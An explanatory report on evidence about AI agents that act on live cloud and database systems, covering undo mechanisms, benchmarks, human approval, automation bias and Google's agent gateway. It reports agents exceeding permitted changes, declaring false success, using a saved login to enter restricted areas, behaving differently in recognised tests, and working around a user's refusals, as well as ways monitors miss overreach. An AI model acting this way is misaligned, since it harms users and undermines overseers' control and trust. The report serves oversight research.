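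Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs a sequence of up to 20 commands, called a transaction, and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise an undo agent restores the recorded state, and STRATUS can try something else. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops a service, installs a new version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 22 while the service is down, then falls to 11, so the change stays. If the new version is faulty, severity rises to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes everything and severity returns to 15.

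Each repair STRATUS attempts either leaves severity no higher than before or returns it to its earlier value, so no number of repairs can leave severity higher than it started. This proof depends on three assumptions.

The system must accept changes from only one person or program at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, and its detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. But the lock does not stop an engineer or a separate scaling program from making changes. If an engineer corrects a memory limit during an agent's repair, a later undo could erase the correction along with the agent's changes.

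Undo must restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS keeps its changes in a stack and reverses the latest first. Order matters for tuning as well. Suppose an agent cuts the shop's connections from 200 to 20 and then raises `work_mem` to 64 megabytes. Each step is safe when made, but undoing only the first would bring back 200 connections at 64 megabytes each, the combination that crashes the server.

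STRATUS also refuses commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It uses dry runs where they exist, and it blocks commands that wait for typed input, which would otherwise have made up 10.5% of the GPT-4o version's commands and left the agent hanging. The researchers acknowledge that the list of forbidden commands may be incomplete and that perfect undo is difficult when a program keeps internal state or has already affected something outside the system.

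The final assumption is that risk is bounded, so each transaction is limited to 20 commands. That doesn't limit the time, so one slow command could still leave a service half-repaired for an hour. The proof also covers only the states before and after each transaction, which are the ones the other agents see, while customers see the states in between, including the 30.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two public benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Each benchmark runs a small emulated cloud system and introduces a fault that the agent has to fix, such as a service listening on the wrong port. To see what undo contributed, they also tested one version that retried without undoing failed attempts and another that made only one attempt. They used GPT-4o for all results below.

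| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best rival agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it, because a failed attempt often left the system harder to repair. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS cleared the fault by restarting the failed programs, which worked because the program that injected the faults did not recognise the restarted copies. The researchers say this may not work in reality, where a wrong configuration survives a restart. The ITBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well STRATUS repairs systems, and almost no evidence of whether undo helps.

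Each of the 13 problems is worth 7.7 percentage points, and the AIOpsLab result comes from a model released in 2024. STRATUS was also slow, averaging 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for the best rival. It retried at least once in more than 80% of problems, and on a live service customers would have experienced those failed attempts. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research in the field, notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

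The rule needs a different measure for tuning, because severity is already zero in a working system, which has no alerts, missed targets or unhealthy machines. If a new setting raises the shop's 99th percentile latency from 150 to 190 milliseconds, severity is still zero and STRATUS would keep the change. A performance floor like OnlineTune's would catch the slowdown.

### What rollback cannot restore

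Rollback restores the previous configuration, but it may not undo every effect of the change. Failed requests are the most common example. If the shop handles 100 requests a second and sends 5% of them to its canary, a ten-minute trial exposes 3,000 requests to the change. If half of those fail, rollback prevents further failures, but 1,500 requests have already failed. Some of those may have been partly processed. For example, a customer whose payment went through before the error page appeared may pay again and need a refund.

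Deleted data can be restored only from a copy, and a copy is always somewhat old. If the shop makes a backup at midnight and an agent deletes the orders table at 2 p.m., restoring the backup loses 14 hours of orders, unless the shop has also saved the log of changes since then. The agent may also delete the recent backups along with the data, as happened at PocketOS. Changing a setting to weaken crash protection can lose data less visibly. The agent can quickly restore the old value, but if the server crashed before then, the last second of confirmed orders may be lost.

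A cache is easier to replace, since the data is still on disk, but the database needs time to read it again. Suppose a larger server has a 40-gigabyte cache and its disk delivers 40 megabytes a second when reading scattered data. Refilling the cache takes about 17 minutes, and queries are slower until then. PostgreSQL must restart to change the size of its cache, and restarting empties it, so a failed trial causes two slow periods for the shop, one after the change and one after the rollback. A monitoring program that checks right after the rollback may wrongly report that the rollback failed.

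Removing an index takes a moment, but rebuilding it can take hours because the database has to read the whole table and sort the entries. For a one-terabyte table on a disk that reads 100 megabytes a second, the reading alone takes almost three hours, and it competes with customers' queries. Until the new index is ready, queries that relied on the old one may have to read the entire table too.

An agent can often avoid this by making a reversible change first. MySQL, for example, can hide an index from its query planner while continuing to update it. If queries slow down, the agent can make the index visible again, which ends the problem at once. How long the agent should wait before deleting the index depends on how often the rarest query that needs it runs. A month would cover the shop's monthly sales report. Azure requires 90 days without use before it drops an index, but even that could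 be too short for an index that only the annual accounts rely on.

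## How strong is the evidence that these agents can be trusted to act?

Canaries and rollback limit the damage from a bad change, but they don't indicate how often to expect one. Researchers have published almost no measurements of how often language-model agents make bad changes in production.

### Four grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues sort evaluations into four grades, excluding untested proposals. The web shop could use any of the four to evaluate its agent.

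The easiest evidence to gather is a benchmark result. A team sets PostgreSQL's `work_mem` badly on a test copy of its database and checks whether the agent notices. Benchmarks are good for comparing agents because other teams can run the same cases, but staged faults tend to be more clear-cut than those that arise naturally.

A replay tests the agent on records of the shop's own past incidents. The faults are realistic, but the records show only the results of what the engineers did. If the agent proposes a setting of 12 megabytes where the engineers chose 16, nobody can know how 12 would have worked. A replay also covers only the incidents that someone detected and wrote up.

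In a deployment or user study, engineers work with the agent for some months. This shows that people use the agent, but it doesn't establish that the agent improved the service. If latency fell during those months, the cause might have been a new server.

Only a controlled comparison in production can establish whether these agents can be trusted to act. A company with 300 databases could pick half at random, let the agent tune those, leave the rest to engineers, and count slow requests and outages in both groups.

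An evidence grade applies only to the part of a system that researchers evaluated. Microsoft's RCACopilot, for example, includes a program that collects diagnostic data in production, but the developers tested the language model's diagnoses on a year of past incidents, so the diagnoses have only replay evidence.

### An audit of 22 systems

Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only give advice. Six choose their own queries but change nothing, and two change the system they work on. Twelve of the 22 have evidence from a deployment or user study, but most of that evidence concerns advice or investigation.

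Two of the agents, Nissist and STRATUS, make changes. Nissist reads troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports, and passes the rest to an engineer. Its evidence is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which did not analyze rollback. Researchers have tested STRATUS only on benchmarks. Neither agent has controlled evidence from production. Zhao and colleagues explain that there is less evidence for agents with more authority because an agent that acts exposes customers to the errors the experiment is meant to count.

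Researchers also evaluated none of the systems in the audit in act-on-approval mode. Products such as Azure SRE Agent offer this mode, so customers use it without the kind of published measurements the audit looked for.

Zhao and colleagues curated the 22 systems from searches and citations up to August 2026 and excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. The list is not exhaustive, and companies may run agents that act on live systems but publish little about them. All 22 systems deal with incidents, and none tunes settings. AgenticDB does tune settings, but if it were included, it would have only benchmark evidence.

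Bilal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey of 185 sources, which does cover configuration changes. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

### Narya, a controlled comparison in production

Zhao and colleagues found one controlled production result in the wider literature, and it predates language-model agents. It comes from Narya, a Microsoft system that began running in Azure in June 2019. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya's first 15 months.

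Azure rents out virtual machines, and each physical server hosts several of them. Narya uses written rules and a conventional machine-learning model to predict which servers will soon fail. Azure's earlier policy treated all these servers the same way. It blocked new virtual machines, tried to move the running ones elsewhere without stopping them, waited seven days, forced out any that remained, and sent the server for repair. When the prediction was wrong, the forced moves interrupted customers unnecessarily. About one in five of Narya's predictions is wrong, so the choice of response matters.

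Narya picks from a short list of prepared responses. It can steer new virtual machines away from the server, move the existing ones, restart the server's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, or do nothing. It assigns servers to these responses at random and counts the interruptions that follow to find out which response works best for a given kind of warning.

Several details keep the comparison fair:

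- A server that triggers the same warning twice gets the same response both times. Otherwise the second result would partly reflect the condition that caused the first.
- Counting starts when Narya decides, not when it acts. If a server fails while Narya is still preparing to move its virtual machines, that failure counts against moving them, just as it would count against doing nothing.
- Interruptions on the servers that receive the moved machines count too.
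- Narya watches each server for 10 to 30 days.

Once one response is clearly better, Narya applies it everywhere. In some experiments, Narya instead shifts gradually towards the better response and still tries the others in 5–10% of cases, because conditions may change. Engineers can limit how often Narya chooses each response and prohibit some responses for certain failures.

Across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targets by an estimated 26.2% compared with the old policy. Knowing the best response from the start would have reduced them by 35.4%. In their summary, Levy and colleagues report the 26% reduction for a 15-month period, but their evaluation gives it for March 2020 alone. Monthly reductions in 2020 mostly ranged from 20% to 40%.

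The engineers also learned from the experiments that some of their expectations were wrong. After a few promising offline tests, they tried the restart on servers with disk controller errors. It failed on all 51 servers where Narya attempted it, because they did not meet the conditions for it. In an earlier experiment on the same error, moving virtual machines away seemed to bring little benefit at first, and the benefit became significant only after several months. The median experiment took 29.5 days to reach a result and the longest took 140, whereas most of AgenticDB's benchmark runs lasted a minute.

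Microsoft evaluated its own system, Narya, and people still analyse the results because counting interruptions misses some harm to customers. Outdated rules sometimes marked many servers as failing within a short time, so the team added rate limits and a separate program to catch such errors. Narya's successor has run since 2024, and Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* credits it with cutting reboots by at least another 36%.

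The evidence for Narya is strong because its problem is narrow. Narya has a few prepared responses, an outcome that is easy to count, and enough similar servers to compare. An agent that can type any command into a database has none of these advantages. Bilal and colleagues warn against using evidence about one kind of system to justify trust in another. In their example, a conventional program that checks network changes may be a good safeguard, but its record doesn't show that a language-model agent has worked safely with that check in place. The same limit applies to the best production evidence on tuning, which comes from Autopilot and Azure's automatic indexing, because neither used a language model to choose its changes.

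### Test environments where agents make changes

Most evidence about language-model agents with write access comes from staged faults in test environments such as AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS in both. *SREGym* (2026) argues that earlier environments could not simulate realistic failures, and describes a successor with background noise and more complex failures.

These environments differ in what they accept as a repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compared them and found no stated check for side effects in AIOpsLab, ITBench or SREGym. An agent could clear an alert in ITBench by damaging something else and still pass. *Incident-Arena* adds such checks. So do DBA-Bench, which tests repairs on live PostgreSQL databases, and the environment for longer runs in *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026). *InfraBench* (2026) also monitors risky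 actions and side effects in infrastructure work.

| Environment | What counts as a repair | Side effects checked? | Best result for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is running | No | 69.2% (STRATUS) |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | No | 50.0% (STRATUS) |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No | 78.5% |
| DBA-Bench | The database is repaired safely | Yes | 17.9% (human administrators: 93.4%) |
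| Incident-Arena | Service recovers under load and the repair lasts | Yes | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | The symptoms end before researchers remove the fault | Yes, but mostly outside the main score | 2.4% |

The STRATUS results come from runs with GPT-4o, an older model. The SREGym figure comes from Tian and colleagues, and the DBA-Bench figures come from Fu and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the agents, but a high score on a test where nobody checks for side effects is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

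Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, using copies of real applications such as an online shop. After each repair, they kept traffic running for three minutes. They also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had protected the data and changed only what the task allowed. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate.

The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit in 448 trials, about 15% of the total. Most of these settings belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. In 57 cases the agent changed the right setting but went past its limit, and in 51 it changed protected PostgreSQL settings. Fu and colleagues counted breaches without measuring damage, so some of the changes may have been harmless. A program like the one that enforces the shop's `work_mem` ceiling could have blocked many of them.

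Agents also had trouble judging when to stop. They failed 41% of the trials in which they made every change in the reference solution. Some declared success before the service had recovered, and others undid their own work, for example by raising a connection limit past its maximum after setting it correctly. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that continued. Some may have continued because the service was still in trouble, so the extra changes may not explain the whole gap.

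*SRE-Marathon* is a harsher test, in which about 60 faults arrive in an hour, roughly six are active at once, and each disappears after 4 to 12 minutes whether or not the agent has repaired it. Tian and colleagues tested nine language-model agents, each with two inexpensive models, and one program that follows fixed rules. The best language-model agent scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. The fixed-rule program came second with 33.5 and had the highest repair rate, 2.4%. The schedule is deliberately extreme, so these figures do not predict how an agent would do in an ordinary hour.

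Tian and colleagues also compared each run with one in which nobody acted. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users had worse service with the agent or rules than without them, and in the worst case degraded traffic was 50% higher. Small differences may be due to chance, because one agent that apparently made no changes still did 7% better than inaction with one model. Up to 35% of an agent's changes affected services outside the incident it was handling. None attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test system. The main score penalises only forbidden operations, so an agent can score well while making service worse.

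Agents can diagnose an incident correctly and still choose a bad repair. Fu and colleagues report that, in a study by Qi and colleagues, agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5–62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the shop runs its agent through 300 independent trials and no change does any harm. The true rate of harmful changes could still be above zero, since a rare error may simply not have come up. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, a statistician looks for the rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

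(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

With no harmful changes in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful changes is 0.99%. At that rate, an agent making 50 changes a day would make about one harmful change every two days. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. One harmful change among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

When an agent has caused no harm in its trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful changes is about 3 divided by the number of trials. At 50 changes a day, the agent makes 18,250 changes a year, so lowering the bound to one harmful change a year would take about 55,000 clean trials, or three years of its daily work. The shop would probably replace the model several times before then, and each new model might behave differently. Zhao and colleagues recommend withdrawing an agent's authority when its evidence, tools or conditions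 change materially, until new tests support restoring it.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and test cases seldom are. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 20 tasks that the agent ran 15 times each. If it handles a task safely once, it will probably do so again, so the fifteenth run adds less information than the first. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as:

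effective trials = 300 ÷ (1 + (15 − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result).

| ρ | Effective trials | Upper bound on harm rate | Harmful changes at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | One every two days |
| 0.2 | 79 | 3.7% | About two a day |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.7% | About four a day |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | About seven a day |

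The shop cannot estimate ρ from 300 results with no failures, because the results don't vary. It has to assume a value or, better, test more tasks instead of repeating the same ones.

*Incident-Arena* shows how much repeated tasks can add to the uncertainty of a result. Its 3,000 trials cover only 20 tasks, with 150 trials each. Fu and colleagues compared the lowest and highest levels of reasoning effort for eight models, with 480 trials at each level, and the pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%. Allowing for the repeated tasks, they estimated that the true difference was between a loss of 4.8 points and a gain of 13.8. That range would have been about a third narrower if they had treated the trials as independent.

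Harmful changes can cluster in production too. An average of one every two days might mean three months with none, then a day when the agent makes the same mistake on 45 databases.

Even many varied trials provide little evidence about how an agent will behave in conditions they leave out. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes replications of 96 reported incidents involving agents. In one case, from a Medicare website, agents used a browser's saved login to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions that recreated the incident, but in none of 30 control sessions. A tester who ran only the control sessions would have calculated an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of such entries, and that bound would not have applied once the circumstances changed. Across the replications, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18–33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of controls.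 The incidents were chosen because something had already gone wrong, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. The replications are still a reason for the shop to include a full disk, a misleading log entry and a surge of sale-day customers in its trials.

An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real session, would have identified the test about 83% of the time. Fu and colleagues wrote their own instructions to avoid obvious clues. The shop could reduce this problem by using what Zhao and colleagues call shadow mode, in which the agent works from live telemetry but cannot change anything. Engineers could then count its unsafe proposals, but they would not discover the harm that a safe-looking proposal would cause if applied.

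## Does human approval make a change safer?

An agent that has passed 300 trials without harm could still make a harmful change every other day, so a company may want a person to approve each change first. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer knows and how carefully they check. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems and found no test of an agent acting with human approval, so most of the evidence comes from coding agents, medicine and surveys of software teams.

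### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer may know about events that don't show up in the telemetry yet. Suppose the web shop's agent proposes on a Thursday to cut the database from four copies to three, because none has used more than 40% of its processors for a month. But the marketing team has emailed 200,000 customers a discount code that starts working on Friday, and an engineer who has seen the email rejects the proposal in seconds. The shop could connect the agent to the marketing calendar, but someone would have to foresee the need before the first promotion.

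A reviewer can also question the agent's goal. An agent told to sort order histories faster will propose more memory for sorts. An engineer reviewing the change might ask why the page fetches all 50,000 of a wholesaler's orders when it displays only 20. With a suitable index, fetching the latest 20 would need no large sort.

Approval also makes someone accountable, which is one purpose of rules such as the peer review that Amazon introduced after the Kiro incident. Accountability may make people check more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, and says that the strength of this bias appears to vary with accountability. But an engineer who has only 30 seconds and a one-line description can't check much, so approval mostly determines who is blamed if the change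 goes wrong.

### Approval boards and failure rates

Software companies used human approval long before they had agents. Many require a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that wrote a change, to approve it before release. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google research programme that relies mainly on surveys. Its *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on a 2019 report, found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure. External review was, however, associated with slower delivery. DORA suggests that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier, and that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

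The book *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reported the same pattern and slower recovery from failures. It concluded that external approval is worse than no approval process.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because these are correlations. DORA says that organisations often respond to stability problems by adding approvals. Suppose a company's failure rate is 20%, it sets up an approval board, and the rate falls to 15%. A survey comparing it with a company that has no board and a 15% failure rate would show that boards make no difference.

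DORA still recommends peer review within the team, supported by automated tests, and warns that putting every change through the same process takes attention away from the risky ones. For the shop, that means asking an engineer who runs the database to review the change.

### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither number proves that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

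To measure how often people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked fastest. All the testers were also working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so engineers looking after a live database would probably catch more.

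Auto mode, an automated checker that can replace these requests, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers rejected six. Having a human review the commands it allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw fewer requests might catch more.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and clearly dangerous commands are an easy test of it. In the earlier article, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what a user had authorised. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The shop's dangerous change, setting `work_mem` to 64 megabytes, looks as harmless as a safe one.

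Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Engineers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so the true figures may be worse. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some code, described testing and shipping it without reading it.

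Experienced users are also more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have replaced some approval with supervision. Supervision can work for unreleased code, but it is less useful for a database setting that can crash the server before anyone reacts.

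The number of requests alone can make careful review impossible. If each of a company's 300 databases produces one request a day and a reviewer spends 33 seconds on each request, the work takes almost three hours a day. Careful review would take several times as long.

### Convincing explanations

According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice from automation and to miss problems it didn't flag. A reviewer of the payment failure might approve the wrong rollback, or never consider a cause that the agent left off its list.

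Experts make these errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they reversed their judgement to match the AI's. Of these reversals, 29 corrected an error and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The rate must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where it was right. Time pressure didn't change how often the experts made this kind of error, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

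Language models explain their advice fluently, which makes it seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People are also more likely to skip checking advice when they have a lot to think about. Explanations can help, but mainly when checking them is easier than solving the problem from scratch. A link to a graph of temporary files is therefore more useful to the shop's engineer than a long, confident explanation of sorting.

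Auto mode hides the agent's messages from the checker so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the checker did worse on actions that exceeded a user's authorisation. The checker is a language model, so the result may not apply to people, but research has found that people rely less on an AI's advice if they decide before seeing it. The shop's engineer could form a view from the telemetry and the proposed value before reading the agent's reasons. This takes longer, so it suits a few important changes better than 300 routine ones.

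### The cost of waiting

Suppose a fault makes half of the shop's requests fail at three in the morning, and the agent needs approval to roll back a release. If the shop handles 100 requests a second and the on-call engineer takes 12 minutes to wake up, log in and read the proposal, 36,000 requests fail in the meantime. The engineer is also least able to judge a proposal when just woken in an emergency. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google gives its AI Alert agent only about two minutes to investigate because any delay in mitigation is harmful.

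Most tuning changes can wait until morning. The exceptions, such as adding capacity before a sale, usually have a deadline that people know in advance.

Conditions can change while a request waits for approval, so the program that applies the change should repeat the agent's safety checks once someone has approved it. A request that nobody answers should expire.

### Will engineers still know how to take over?

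In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can weaken the skills it depends on. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators who mostly watch get little practice, so their skills fade. When they take over, something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated system have skills they learned by doing the work manually, which later operators will lack.

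Engineers can also lose their judgment when they only approve changes. For example, an engineer who has approved memory settings for two years without choosing one may no longer notice that 64 megabytes is dangerous.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues take the opposite view, that trying to preserve manual skills that don't scale is counterproductive. They say engineers should instead design the limits on agents, prepare verified examples for testing the agents, and govern their behavior. They also argue that reviewing several times as much code line by line tires reviewers, who then approve everything, so people should review designs and policies.

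Google's engineers are right that nobody can tune 300 databases by hand every day, and a program can enforce a memory ceiling equally well at any hour. But people don't necessarily write good limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with people who had no professional software background. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated agent, and rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or automated review. For most rules, participants chose to have the agent ask them later, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Engineers who know the system should do better, but only if they understand how it fails. For example, whoever set the shop's memory ceiling had to know that a hash table can use twice the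 value of `work_mem`.

Limits also cover only situations someone foresaw. Agents such as Google's AI Operator hand the problems they can't solve to engineers, who therefore get the hardest cases, as Bainbridge predicted. In the DynamoDB outage, for example, AWS's engineers had to improvise the recovery of EC2.

Neither side has measured how quickly operations engineers lose these skills. Bainbridge's argument also fits some work better than others, since an engineer can often roll back a setting and take time to think, but a chemical plant operator may not be able to. The shop's engineers need to keep their understanding of how the database fails more than their speed at typing commands. Bainbridge suggested short, regular periods of manual control or practice on a simulator. The engineers could investigate one incident in ten before opening the agent's report, which would also give them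 an independent check on its diagnosis.

### What an approval request should show

Most approval prompts give people too little information to judge a change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems and found that most ask for approval of a single command or call, which may not reveal its effect. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving an ordinary-looking setup script also allows any code hidden inside it to run.

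Better information helps reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent doing office work. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
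|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of organising them is uncertain, because with 20 people per display the adjusted difference could range from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two displays.

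Even with the best display, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Such requests would be much rarer in production. If 10 in 1,000 were harmful and reviewers made errors at the same rates as the volunteers, they would stop about eight harmful requests and reject about 140 legitimate ones. They would probably also become less watchful, since almost every request they saw would be legitimate.

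For the shop's change to `work_mem`, a useful request might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact difference | `work_mem` from 4 to 12 megabytes on one copy of the database, without a restart |
| Evidence | Traces of the slow query and log entries for its temporary files, with links |
| Predicted effect | 99th percentile latency falls from 225 to below 200 milliseconds; the largest sorts still use the disk |
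| Blast radius | A twentieth of order-history queries; at most 6.7 of 8 gigabytes of memory with 200 connections |
| Way back | Return to 4 megabytes, automatically if more than 2% of requests are slow for five minutes |
| Not tested | Memory use at the busiest hour |

Ordinary code should fill in as much of this as possible from recorded data. Hossain and colleagues built their display from a log of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. They also recommend marking missing evidence as missing, and checking again if the action changes after the review. For the shop, that means an approval for 12 megabytes must not work for 16 megabytes.

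The request should also list earlier changes that affect this one, such as a recent rise in the number of connections.

Finally, the reviewer needs a way to say what a rejection covers. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. If the shop's engineer rejects a higher `work_mem` because memory is scarce, the agent might next raise `hash_mem_multiplier`, which lets hash tables use more of the same memory. The engineer should be able to rule out any change that uses more memory, not just the requested value.

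## Who approves changes today, and what do the rules require?

An approval request has to reach someone with the authority to answer it. Operators and vendors differ on which changes should require that person's approval. Regulators wrote most of the relevant rules before agents could change live systems.

### Google's levels and AI Operator

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade Google's agents on five levels, based on which parts of the work are automated. Monitoring is automated at all five.

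| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out the change | Directs a repair with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

L1 corresponds to "recommend only", L2 to "act on approval", and L3 to "act within limits". An agent at L4 would also handle incidents that no simple procedure covers and try something else if its first repair failed.

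AI Operator, the agent that responds to alerts, works at two of these levels. It repairs minor incidents alone but waits for an engineer to accept its proposal for critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "minor" or "critical". They say that agents should eventually be able to work alone on routine, predictable incidents, such as a local shortage of capacity.

After an alert, AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and chooses a repair. It then waits for a set period and, if the alert hasn't cleared, investigates again and chooses another repair. This loop is close to what the paper reserves for L4, so the levels are less distinct than the table suggests. AI Operator could also change a failing system several times before an engineer steps in, which is what worries Hochstein. Engineers can follow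 its reasoning on a screen and redirect it at any step.

### The gateway between the agent and production

AI Operator cannot run commands on production systems directly. It sends each request to Actus, a separate gateway that checks requests and carries out the ones that pass.

Suppose AI Operator submits a request to drain traffic from a cell (a group of servers). Actus turns the request into a plan with every parameter filled in. It does a dry run, confirms that the plan relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions already under way. It also checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity and that the request is within a global rate limit. These checks are the same whether a person or an agent makes the request. If the plan passes, Actus starts the drain and keeps checking whether it has worked.

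The check for an open incident suits repairs better than tuning. An agent raising `work_mem` to speed up a page that already works would have no incident to cite, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe how an agent would get authority for routine tuning.

Actus can also reduce AI Operator's autonomy for a single request. Google's risk assessment covers releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day, and the service's error budget, the amount of failure its objective still allows. Actus might let AI Operator drain the cell alone on a quiet morning, but during the evening peak, with another incident open in the same region, it would lower the same request from L3 to L2 and ask an engineer.

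This reduces the number of approval requests, which should help engineers read them properly. But the remaining requests arrive when conditions are unusual, and the engineer may already be busy with another incident.

In a severe outage, staff can use what Google calls the Red Button to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 authority from all agents at once. A pause doesn't undo anything, so it can leave a repair half finished.

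Google also gives each agent its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and grants it permissions only when it needs them. Amazon employees said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, so a rule like Google's might have prevented the Cost Explorer outage.

### How Google's agents earn authority

At Google, a new agent initially needs human approval for its repairs, and it gains L3 authority only for specific, well-bounded cases. To qualify, it has to perform well when tested on records of past incidents. Google grades these records by how they were labelled. Software labels the Bronze and Silver records, while human experts verify the Gold ones. Google then calibrates the Silver labels against the Gold records.

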